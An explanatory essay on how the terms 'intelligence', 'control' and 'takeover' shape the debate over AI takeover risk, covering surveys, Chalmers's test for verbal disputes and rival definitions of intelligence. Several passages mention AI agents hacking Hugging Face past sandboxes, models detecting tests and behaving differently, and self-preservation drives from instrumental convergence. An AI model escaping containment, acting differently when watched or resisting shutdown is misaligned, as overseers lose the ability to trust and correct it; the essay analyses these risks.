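# What "intelligence" and "control" mean in the debate over AI takeover, and how the definitions change the risk

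## The claim that AI could overtake humanity, and the two pictures of AI behind the dispute

The debate over AI takeover concerns whether artificial intelligence (AI) could gain decisive power over humanity's future, against human wishes. It is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In a 1951 radio talk, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", the British mathematician Alan Turing argued that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, traces a premise of the standard modern argument for existential risk from AI back to that remark. Historians disagree about how far Turing was joking.

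In another broadcast that year, Turing imagined people keeping the machines "in a subservient position", for instance by cutting the power at strategic moments, and thought humanity should feel humbled even then. He was separating two questions that much of the later argument conflates: whether machines will be more intelligent than people, and whether people will still be in charge of them.

People who warn of an AI takeover say that AI systems may become so capable that they decide what happens on Earth and people can no longer stop them. Critics reply that AI will stay under human direction because people design it, tell it what to do and can switch it off.

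Both have prominent defenders in late 2026. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, opened a lecture series in Toronto in November by saying that the risk of a takeover within three years is high. By "takeover" he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" as humans do now, and that even Donald Trump could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). A week later, he said that the coming year looks "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

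On the other side, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, told Forlini (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026) that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In Seoul later that month, he called AI taking over the world science fiction (박, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, 2026). Michael I. Jordan, another pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (*Michael I. Jordan on AI*, 2026) that even "superintelligence" is "a science-fiction term".

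### Models, training and AI agents

An AI model is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings, billions or trillions in the largest models. It takes in text or images and produces text, images or commands. Engineers use a training procedure to find the settings rather than choosing them by hand. The procedure repeatedly runs the model on data, scores its output and adjusts the settings slightly to improve the score.

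That score is the objective. In the first stage of training a language model, the objective is to predict the next word (or, more precisely, the next fragment of a word) in a text. If the model gives the correct word a probability of 0.25, the penalty is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. If a small change to the settings raises the probability to 0.5, the penalty falls to about 0.69. Later stages reward whole answers or finished tasks instead. In either case the objective describes the training, and knowing it is not enough to predict what the finished model will aim at in a situation unlike the training data, or to establish whether "aim" is the right word at all. A good part of the takeover dispute is about these two questions.

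Researchers often say that AI systems are "grown, not built". Toner (2025) explains the phrase in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* by comparing AI systems with smartphones. Engineers assemble a phone from components and understand how each one works and how they fit together. They can test how a trained model behaves, but they do not understand, part by part, why it behaves that way.

An AI agent, as the industry uses the term, is a model running in a loop with access to tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A program gives the model a task, the model picks an action, and the program carries it out and feeds back the result, repeating until the task is finished or someone stops it. In philosophy, "agent" has an older and stronger sense, meaning a system whose behaviour is best understood as the pursuit of goals across changing circumstances. A product can easily be an AI agent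 without being an agent in this stronger sense, so the shared word causes confusion. LeCun used the industry's term while denying that the systems were agents in the stronger sense when he told Forlini, speaking of recent incidents, that "those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

In May 2025 Toner could still describe ordinary use of AI as opening an app, typing a question, getting an answer and closing the app. By late 2026 AI agents were carrying out long pieces of work with little supervision. Häggström points out in *The overlooked divide in the AI debate* that AI writes a substantial share of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers. The two companies' systems also produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, which Constantin lists as one reason Christiano's view changed. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform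 where developers share models.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across all the relevant cognitive abilities, and superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds them in virtually every domain of interest. Alignment is the match between what a system pursues and what a named party intends. The party needs to be named because a system can do what its developer intended and still work against its user.

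### A controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent

The claim that AI could overtake humanity and the denial of that claim rest on two different pictures of what AI is. In the first, AI is a tool, and the purposes of the people who design and use it explain its effects. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not imply that AI's effects will be minor. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, a habit they see in both utopians and doomsayers.

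Toner has doubts about this picture but calls it a very reasonable starting point, because most technologies work this way and nearly all AI systems did when she spoke. It also simplifies the problem. If AI remains a tool, people can worry less about the system's goals and focus on who is using it and for what.

In the tool picture, AI can still cause harm through serious human failures. LeCun blames the Hugging Face incident on "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the AI agents, and Cerf quotes Jordan comparing the incident to chemical engineers letting explosions happen to see how bad they get. But defenders state the picture ambiguously. Narayanan and Kapoor, in a line that Toner quotes, call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". This combines a prediction that we can stay in control with a recommendation that we should, and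 someone might accept the recommendation precisely because they doubt the prediction.

LeCun's denial also rests on two separate claims. The first is that AI systems do what people ask of them, which, if true, would be reassuring at any level of ability. The second, from the Seoul press conference, is that present AI is not smart enough to control humanity, but that could change within two years. According to 박, LeCun replies that AI advances gradually and in many fields, so no superhuman system will appear suddenly. This is a forecast about the pace of progress, which would need its own evidence and is unrelated to whether AI is a tool.

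In the other picture, a sufficiently capable AI is an agent in the strong sense, and people may be unable to steer it or stop it. Toner gives three reasons to take this seriously that don't depend on AI being conscious. Developers grow models and do not fully understand them. Some models have begun to detect when they are being tested and to behave differently, unlike a phone being tested for waterproofing. And companies have strong commercial reasons to build systems that take on broad, long tasks with little review. People who hold this picture often add instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would have reason to use the same means, such as staying switched on. They can respond to LeCun's phrase "exactly what they've been asked to do" by arguing that asking for a result is not the same as asking for every step taken to reach it.

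Some views fit neither picture. Toner suggests one in between, of AI as an optimisation process like a market or a bureaucracy. People can't put a market down when they have finished with it, and they don't need to think of it as a mind, but it makes sense to ask what it is optimising for. Häggström instead divides people who worry about AI by the reason for their worry. He argues that some think it is dangerous because it is not intelligent enough (it makes things up, or treats loan applicants unfairly) and others because it is becoming too intelligent. The first group can see AI as a tool and still want strict regulation. Someone can therefore believe that AI is a tool without believing it is safe, or that it is an agent without believing it will take over.

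### How AI experts divide

Severin Field, then on an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge, surveyed experts to find out whether their views divide into these two pictures. The survey, published in February 2025, had 111 respondents from 1,090 invitations. Respondents needed a master's-level understanding of machine learning or at least a year of relevant work. They rated nine statements on a five-point scale, said how well they knew various technical terms, read a short piece about AI risk and then rated some of the statements again.

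| Statement | Agree or strongly agree | Field's grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77–78% | agent |
| Some AIs, now or in future, may be moral patients (beings whose welfare matters in itself) | 57% | – |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | agent |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | tool |
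| People can always just turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | tool |
| Safety work slows progress and wastes time | 17% | – |

The nine statements also included that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, which Field put in the tool group, and that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Field concluded from the pattern of answers that experts fall into two clusters, "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". Experts in the two clusters tended to differ on when, if ever, anyone should build AGI.

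They are looser than their names suggest. If 78% think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe and 37% think future AIs will be mere tools, then at least 15% must think both, assuming the same people answered the two questions. Those views are consistent for someone who fears what people will do with the tool. One respondent wrote that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". The two tool statements in the table also differ, since one is about what the system is and the other is about what people can do to it. A system with no goals could still be hard to switch off if enough people depended on it.

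More ambitiously, Field suggested that scepticism about AI risk comes partly from not knowing the safety literature. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of those who didn't know it. Among those who knew "instrumental convergence", 29% expected AI systems to be tools without goals, compared with 41% of those who didn't.

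Only about 26 people knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, so 15% of them is four people. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, which accounts for only around 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could easily run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. The reading exercise was a rough test of Field's suggestion. It changed opinions only slightly, too little to rule out chance, though a few minutes' reading is a weak intervention.

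Field reports in the abstract that 21% of respondents had *heard of* instrumental convergence, but in the body of the paper 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% were unfamiliar with it, which leaves about 16% who knew the term slightly. The 21% is therefore better read as the share with a working knowledge of the concept.

About one in ten survey invitations got a response, few respondents were safety researchers, and people already interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply. Everyone also answered before the AI agents of 2025 and 2026 existed. A respondent who called AI a tool in 2024 was describing something close to a chatbot, and might not say the same now. The survey is decent evidence that some experts hold each picture, but poor evidence of how many do today.

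A much larger survey, by researchers at University College London, asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only about 3% named existential risk, well behind malicious use (10.6%) and misuse (9.9%), and another 4% named alignment and control. This doesn't contradict Field's result, because Field asked whether a risk deserves concern, and a researcher can think it does while worrying more about something else. It would therefore be wrong to quote the 3% as the share of researchers who take the risk seriously, or the 78% as the share who expect a catastrophe.

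### The words in dispute

The terms are becoming less stable as the stakes rise. In September 2026 President Trump argued at the United Nations for calling frontier AI "super intelligence". Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, replied that the terms people use for these systems distort their understanding of them and misdirect their concern. If "super intelligence" covers every advanced system on sale, the claim that it is under control may be true of those systems but provide no information about an intellect far beyond the human.

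The most important terms in this debate are intelligence, dominance, tool, agent, control, loss of control and takeover. Before defining them, it helps to have a way to tell when two people disagree only about a word. Intelligence comes first because the claim that AI will overtake humanity starts from it, and an argument that changes the word's meaning halfway fails whatever the other terms mean. Dominance is next, since being cleverer is different from ruling. Then comes the choice between tool and agent, which decides whether it makes sense to talk of a system's own goals. Control follows, and defining it requires saying who has it and over what. Loss of control and takeover come last because we need to know what control is before we can say how much of it humanity would have to lose for "takeover" to apply.

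## Telling a dispute about words from a dispute about facts

People can argue over a sentence while agreeing on every fact it describes. In 2011 the philosopher David Chalmers set out a general test for such cases in *Verbal Disputes*, starting from an example of William James's. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the tree is always between them, and people disagree about whether he goes round the squirrel. He does if "goes round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means getting round to its back, because the squirrel keeps its belly towards him the whole way. Once people separate these two senses, they have nothing left to argue about.

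Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when the two sides disagree about what a word means and the whole dispute arises from that. A dispute can also be partly verbal, mixed with a real disagreement, and he thinks many philosophical arguments are like this.

Whether a dispute is about words or facts depends on what the two sides believe as well as on the sentence they disagree about. Two people arguing over "the man goes round the squirrel" have a verbal dispute if they agree about how the man and the animal moved, but a factual one if one of them thinks the animal was a mouse. So nobody can tell from the wording alone that "will AI be intelligent?" is a semantic question.

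### Barring the word

The obvious remedy is to ask both sides to define their terms. But people often can't say exactly what they mean by a word they use perfectly well, so Chalmers proposes a method that doesn't need definitions:

1. Bar the contested word and its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence without the word that the two sides still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute.
3. If there is one, argue about that instead. If there isn't, the dispute was probably about the word.

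A new sentence counts as part of the old dispute if both sides, being reasonable, would accept the original sentence if they came to accept the new one, and would reject the original if they came to reject the new one.

Suppose two people disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer. If they stop using the word "murderer", they will probably still disagree about whether he used the knife, so their dispute is factual. If they disagree instead about whether Pluto is a planet, they may well agree about its size, its orbit and everything near it, in which case their dispute is verbal. They could still argue about how astronomers ought to use the word "planet", but Chalmers doesn't count that as a remaining dispute about Pluto, because it bears on Pluto only through the word's meaning.

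When people use two definitions of a word, Chalmers gives each its own label. If one person says freedom is the ability to do what one wants and another says it is the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices, he would call the first freedom₁ and the second freedom₂. They can then ask whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂, which may be what they really disagreed about. Chalmers argues that once people agree on everything else about freedom₁ and freedom₂, any remaining question about which is *really* freedom is only about usage, and linguists or psychologists can investigate it.

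Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent proponent of the view that AI could destroy humanity, had given similar advice in 2008. He called it "tabooing" a word, after the party game in which players describe a word without saying it. The method also works for one person thinking alone. Someone who predicts superintelligence by 2030 can try to say what the system will do that no system does now. They will either arrive at a prediction that others can check or find that they had nothing definite in mind.

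The method doesn't work for words so basic that barring them leaves no way to express the disagreement. If a language's only moral word were "good", two speakers could disagree about ethics but be unable to say how without using it. Chalmers expects this to be rare in English. "Conscious" may be such a word, but "intelligent" probably isn't, since we can describe what a machine can do in many other ways.

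### Russell and Mitchell on "true AI"

In February 2021, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell debated AI risk on the Munk Debates podcast. The motion counted "the quest for true AI" among the gravest threats to humanity's existence today (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates*, 2021). Russell argued for it and Mitchell against. According to the Computing Community Consortium, a research body on whose council Mitchell sat, Russell cited King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that.

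Much of the debate was about what "intelligence" means. The fullest account of this part is *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a blog post from the same year. It is one listener's reading, and the listener admits to being more used to Russell's sense of the word. According to the post, Mitchell said that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people mean when they give it incomplete instructions. She argued that a machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to finish a simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, so it would be a mistake to call it superhumanly intelligent. Russell answered that a powerful system could pursue goals that are good or bad for people, and that defining "good" as a single objective is very hard.

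The listener concluded that Russell and Mitchell were using the same word for two things. Russell meant the capacity to influence the future flexibly to serve many different goals, while Mitchell meant something closer to being friendly or helpful. The listener didn't think the two really disagreed about powerful machines or whether such machines might be dangerous.

The test gives a less tidy result. Call Russell's property *effectiveness*, and use *good sense* for doing what people mean even when they say it badly. Mitchell's point becomes that a machine which burned up the universe for a small task would lack good sense, and Russell can happily agree. His own point becomes that a very effective machine could pursue harmful goals. It is much less clear that Mitchell would accept this, because "good sense" covers both understanding what people mean and acting on it. Once we separate those,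 the two might still disagree about any of these claims:

- A machine could not be effective enough to threaten humanity without understanding what people mean.
- A machine that understood what people mean would act on it.
- Developers will not build very effective machines that lack good sense.

Mitchell's example suggests that she would accept the first claim because a machine with so little common sense would fail at many other tasks. Russell could accept it too, since understanding people is useful for almost any large goal.

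They are more likely to disagree about the second claim. A commenter on the blog post argues that a capable AI might well distinguish what we say from what we mean, but that nothing guarantees it would then correct its own aims to match. People can discover what their parents wanted them to want and still want something else. The third claim is a forecast about engineering and companies.

Defining the words would not settle any of these. Experiments on trained models bear on the second, and the record of what companies build and release bears on the third. If Mitchell came to reject both, she would lose the reason she gave here for opposing the motion, although she might have others, such as that very effective machines are a long way off. So the exchange seems to be partly about words, but it also involves a factual disagreement that neither of them had stated clearly.

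### Words that carry praise

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that defining a contested word does not always end the dispute. If one person says a picture is painted in oils and another says it is painted in tempera, they still agree about what painting in oils is. He thought that some concepts, such as art and social justice, lack this background agreement. To call something art is partly to praise it as an achievement, and people can reasonably give different weight to different aspects of that achievement. They can therefore go on giving good arguments for their own use of the word indefinitely.

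If "intelligent" is a word of this kind, Mitchell may have understood exactly how Russell used it and objected to complimenting a machine that wrecks everything for the sake of a trivial task. Using two labels would not satisfy her if her concern is which kind of machine people admire and try to build.

Chalmers accepts part of this. He notes that calling an act "torture" or "terrorism" can greatly change people's attitude to it, however carefully a philosopher distinguishes the senses. Yet even here, people can state the disagreement without the word, by asking whether researchers should aim for effectiveness by itself or only for effectiveness together with good sense. This is a question of values, which someone choosing the goals of a research programme has to answer, but someone who only wants to estimate the chance of a takeover can leave open.

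Choosing a definition is therefore a practical decision. Chalmers would have us ask what we want to use the word "intelligence" for, rather than what intelligence is, and then look for a property that suits that use. For judging takeover risk, the word should pick out abilities that would help a system achieve its goals despite human resistance. A definition that makes every intelligent machine benevolent doesn't work here because it leaves us without a name for the case people are worried about. For deciding whether to let an AI system manage a hospital's records, a definition that includes good judgement might be more useful. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and LeCun have argued publicly over whether human intelligence is "general", and their disagreement is partly about which definition to use.

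Chalmers points out that what legally counts as "marriage" or "murder" may be a verbal question and still change people's lives. Similarly, if a statute restricted "superintelligence", its definition of the word would determine which companies had to obey it.

### How much of the public debate is about words

*Why They Disagree* (December 2025) attempts to measure what divides people on AI risk. The researchers gave language models transcripts of 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show, recorded between 2018 and April 2025. The models extracted each guest's conclusions about AI, broke the reasoning into premises and sorted the premises into five types. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared and merged their answers. The models also supplied premises the guests had left unstated, and about 96% of the chains of reasoning contained at least one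 of these.

There were 26 optimistic and 43 pessimistic conclusions on existential risk. Pairing each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one gave 1,118 pairs, and the models found a disagreement in 1,072 of them. They then searched for the root of each disagreement, a conflict between premises that did not depend on an earlier conflict. A revised analysis that includes later episodes covers 7,477 pairs. The table gives each type's share of the root disagreements and, in brackets, its share of all premises.

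| Type of premise | Example | December 2025 | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Gradual progress leaves time to develop safety measures | 37% (28%) | 40% (29%) |
| Forecast | Human-level AI will not arrive in a single event | 27% (15%) | 26% (11%) |
| Present or past fact | Current systems already behave in unintended ways | 19% (38%) | 19% (39%) |
| Definition | "Existential risk" means the destruction of humanity | 17% (4%) | 4% (5%) |
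| Value | The destruction of humanity would be bad | 1% (15%) | 11% (17%) |

In both versions, more than four-fifths of the root disagreements are about facts, predictions or causes. This is decent evidence that the debate is not mostly confusion over words. When the researchers grouped the disputes over causes, they repeatedly found a split between people who see AI as something humans design and people who see it as emerging from a process humans can't fully control. This split is close to the contrast between the tool and agent pictures.

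The figure for definitions is much less reliable. In the December version, definitions were the root of disagreement almost five times as often as their share of the premises would predict. In the revised version, they were the root slightly less often than predicted, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Because the result changed so much between versions, we can't use it to estimate how much of the debate is verbal.

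The types may also misclassify disputes. One of the researchers' main examples compares LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The models traced their disagreement to two premises, LeCun's that people can control AI behaviour through design and Yampolskiy's that controlling superintelligence is impossible, and labelled the conflict factual. But LeCun's premise is about AI and Yampolskiy's is about superintelligence, and the two men may not mean the same thing by "control". If they don't, part of the conflict is verbal. The opposite mistake is also possible. The revised version labels as definitional a dispute over whether claims without testable hypotheses are mere speculation, which is really a dispute about standards of evidence. To find out how much of the debate is verbal, someone would have to ask the speakers to restate their views without the disputed words, which the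 researchers did not do.

Two human reviewers checked 200 of the chains in the revised version, found nothing invented and had no reservations about 196 of them. Finding the conflicts was harder, and on existential risk the two models located the same conflict at the same point in the reasoning only about 60% of the time. The 7,477 pairs also overlap heavily because each optimistic conclusion is paired with dozens of pessimistic ones, so they contain far less information than 7,477 separate arguments would. Guests on one podcast, about 88% of them men, are also a poor sample of the people who disagree about AI.

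### "Just semantics" and winning by definition

Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the proper response to a verbal dispute is to declare it over. When a dispute is wrongly diagnosed as verbal, people stop arguing about something that matters. Anyone who dismissed the disagreement between Russell and Mitchell as semantics would never get as far as asking whether a machine that understands our wishes would act on them.

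A simple way to test the claim that a dispute is "just semantics" is to ask the person making it to write down the facts both sides supposedly accept, without using the contested word. If either side disputes any of those facts, the disagreement isn't merely verbal. The same exercise exposes false agreement. A company director and a senator may both say that AI must stay under human control, when the director means that the company can retrain its models and the senator means that the government can stop the company.

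The other mistake is to try to win an argument by definition. Someone might argue that a truly intelligent machine would know better than to destroy humanity, so the quest for true AI is safe. We can make the first claim true by choosing what "truly intelligent" means. But the Munk motion was about the quest, which could produce a machine that is extremely effective but not truly intelligent in Mitchell's sense. To rule this out, we would need evidence about what developers will build.

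The investor Marc Andreessen, another guest in *Why They Disagree*, says it is contradictory to imagine an AI capable enough to destroy the world but limited enough to follow a rule blindly. This is true only if being "capable" includes questioning one's own goals. If it doesn't, he has described a machine that is very good at getting results but bad at judging which are worth getting, and whether such a machine could exist is a factual question.

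People who fear a takeover can make the same mistake. If "superintelligence" means a system that can defeat every human attempt to stop it, then by definition nobody could control one, but that gives no reason to think anyone will ever build one. Some critics say the standard argument for AI risk has a related flaw, because "intelligence" means one thing in the claim that machines will surpass us and another in the claim that they will be dangerous.

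## Choosing a definition of intelligence

In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about 70 definitions of intelligence from dictionaries, psychologists and their own field. Only a handful come up in arguments about AI takeover. Some define intelligence by the range of things a system can do, others by how well it achieves goals or how efficiently it learns. A system can do well by one definition and badly by another, so anyone who claims that machines will become more intelligent than people has to say which definition they mean.

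A definition of intelligence for judging takeover risk should pick out abilities that would help a system against human resistance, and it should let someone check for those abilities before the system uses them.

### Breadth measured against people

Researchers usually define superintelligence as the philosopher Nick Bostrom did in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program doesn't qualify however well it plays, because chess is a single domain. Bostrom left open how the system works and whether it is conscious. A superintelligence could think better than people do, think as they do but much faster, or consist of many lesser minds working together, so a large enough team of AI agents might count.

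Anything that met this definition would be worth worrying about, since it would greatly exceed people at nearly everything, including hacking and persuasion. But a takeover might not require such broad ability. A system that was unbeatable at hacking and persuasion but mediocre at law and medicine would not be a superintelligence, so the absence of superintelligence today does not rule out a system that could take over.

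General intelligence is a broad set of cognitive abilities, usually judged against the human range, and AGI is a machine that has it. The most detailed attempt to make this measurable is *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. They count a system as AGI if it matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To test this, they took ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from patterns in people's test results, and made each ability worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored a little under 60%. Both scored zero for storing long-term memories.

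The total can be misleading. A system with full marks on nine abilities and none for memory would score 90%, the same as a system that scored 90% on each of the ten. The first would struggle to carry out a plan lasting months unless its developers found a way to make up for the missing memory, while the second might manage quite well. Psychologists can learn a lot about a person from a few tests because people who do well on one tend to do well on the others, but AI models' abilities are much more uneven.

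Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from "self-sustaining AI", which can operate indefinitely by itself, acquire resources and defend its existence. They don't treat AGI as the point at which AI becomes dangerous. Self-sustaining AI is closer to what a takeover would require, and a system might meet that definition while failing several of the tests for AGI.

OpenAI's charter instead measures breadth by jobs, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This definition is useful for asking how soon people might lose their economic influence. It is a poor warning sign for a sudden takeover, because a shortage of good robots could keep AI from outperforming plumbers and nurses long after it had become better than generals at military strategy.

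### Achieving goals in many environments

Legg and Hutter made a proposal of their own in 2007, which doesn't mention people at all. In their view, intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses each action on the basis of everything the agent has done and observed so far.
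- μ is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer could simulate, provided that its total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
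- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's overall score, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence.

Suppose there are only three environments and two agents.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.8 |
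| Third | 5 | 0.03125 | 0 | 1 |

Agent A scores 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. Agent B scores 0.125 + 0.1 + 0.03125, or about 0.256. The scores are almost equal, even though A fails completely in two of the three environments, because A is perfect in the simplest one. If the first environment instead has complexity 5 and the third has complexity 2, A's score drops to about 0.031 and B's rises to about 0.366. On this measure, B is now nearly twelve times as intelligent as A, although neither agent has changed.

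The reversal could happen because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for chess makes chess very simple. Switching languages can change a complexity by no more than a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This hardly matters for very long programs, but a few bits matter a great deal for the simplest environments, which have the largest individual weights in the formula. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that, for any agent a computer can run, some choice of language brings its score as close as desired to the maximum. There is also no general method for computing K, so nobody can work out an exact score.

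Another drawback for risk arguments is that the formula gives almost no weight to complicated environments. Suppose that the shortest program simulating a world in which people try to stop an AI is 1,000 bits long, which is surely a huge underestimate. That environment could add at most 2^(−1000) to the score, which is less than 10^(−300). Two agents could therefore have practically identical scores even if only one of them could defeat a government. A defender of the formula could reply that an agent that does well in so many simple environments must be a good learner and would probably cope with complicated ones too. That may be right, but the prediction about complicated environments is what matters for the risk, and it needs its own evidence.

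The rewards also come from the environment, so a very capable system with aims of its own might ignore them and get a low score.

The idea behind the formula is more useful for risk arguments than the formula itself. Instrumental intelligence is a system's skill at achieving its goals, whatever they are. Russell meant something like this by "intelligence" in his debate with Mitchell. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis also mean something like this when they claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

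### Learning new skills efficiently

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task shows little about intelligence, because developers can produce skill by using enough data or by building the necessary knowledge into the program. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from the old. If two programs start with the same knowledge and learn to play a new game equally well, but one needs 50 practice games and the other 50 million, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

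Chollet also made a set of puzzles, called ARC, to test this. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model solved about 76% of a test set, and about 88% when it used 172 times as much computing power. Someone who only counts correct answers would call the second run more intelligent, but someone who cares about efficiency would see the same system using far more computing power for slightly better results.

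How efficiently an AI learns matters for takeover because no AI can practise on real takeovers. A system that could only repeat skills it had practised would be easier to contain, since its opponents could do something new. But inefficient learners can be dangerous too. The program that needed 50 million games of practice still wins, and once developers have trained it, every copy has the skill.

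### "General" and "universal" intelligence

In December 2025 LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised. He said people are bad at chess, for example, because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence.

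Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but his point was about what a brain could learn in principle. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program, and he described brains and today's large AI models as approximations of one. He argued that such a system could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

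LeCun answered that their disagreement was largely about vocabulary, and added a calculation that treats the optic nerve as a million fibres, each either on or off. A task such as deciding whether a scene contains a cat is then a rule that turns a million bits into a yes or no, and there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules. If a brain has 10^14 connections and each stores 32 bits, it can be in at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) states. The first number's exponent has 301,030 digits and the second's has 16, so a brain can follow only a vanishingly small share of the possible rules.

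Chalmers's method suggests that LeCun was mostly right about the vocabulary. Without the words "general" and "universal", the two men agree that a real brain can master only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks, and Hassabis has no reason to dispute the calculation. They still disagree about whether systems like today's will soon match people. The Decoder quotes LeCun calling predictions of AGI within a year or two "completely delusional". This disagreement is about facts, and it affects how soon any takeover could happen.

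Their argument about the human brain is much less relevant to takeover. To defeat people, an AI would only need to be better than them at the tasks that decide a conflict, such as finding flaws in software or winning allies. People can do all of these tasks to some extent, so the tasks fall within the tiny fraction LeCun describes. Whatever else a brain could learn with unlimited time wouldn't help people who had to respond within a week.

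### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors proposed replacing AGI as a goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). Their paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), defines SAI as the capacity to adapt so as to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's view, but they refuse to call such a system "general" and don't want to use human performance as the standard for progress.

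They argue that a good definition must describe something achievable, be consistent and allow measurement. In their view, Legg and Hutter's definition describes something unachievable, because no system with finite resources can do well in every computable environment. They call Hendrycks and colleagues' definition inconsistent because it treats human abilities as general. Testing for AGI in OpenAI's sense would require an ever-growing list of tasks.

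SAI doesn't clearly pass these tests either. Measuring how fast a system can learn "any task humans can do" also requires a very long list of tasks, and Goldfeder and colleagues say they have not precisely defined which tasks are useful. A system could also learn very quickly but stop improving before it got as good as people.

Their main argument for specialisation uses the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method beats all others when averaged over every possible problem. They conclude that a system that concentrates on folding proteins will do it better than one that also folds laundry. But the average includes problems with no pattern to learn, and a takeover would happen in the real world, which has plenty of patterns. The leading developers' general-purpose models now write software and prove theorems, so breadth hasn't prevented them from excelling at difficult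 work. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that some large models send different queries to different specialised parts. That may explain why the models work, but a set of specialists that acts as one system can be as dangerous as a single generalist.

LeCun is one of the best-known critics of takeover warnings, but a system with SAI would have most of the abilities that worry people. Humans can deceive, hack and plan military campaigns, so by definition the system could learn to do each of these better than they can. To argue that it would be safe, LeCun has to rely on what it would want or what people would let it do. He makes the first argument in the same podcast, where he says that being intelligent doesn't make something want to dominate.

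### Searle's objection that computers have no intelligence

The philosopher John Searle denied that any computer running a program is literally intelligent. In 1980 he imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book for matching Chinese symbols with other symbols. People pass in questions in Chinese, and the man follows the rules to send back answers good enough to convince native speakers that he knows Chinese. He still doesn't understand a word, and Searle argued that a computer doesn't either, because all it does is follow rules for symbols.

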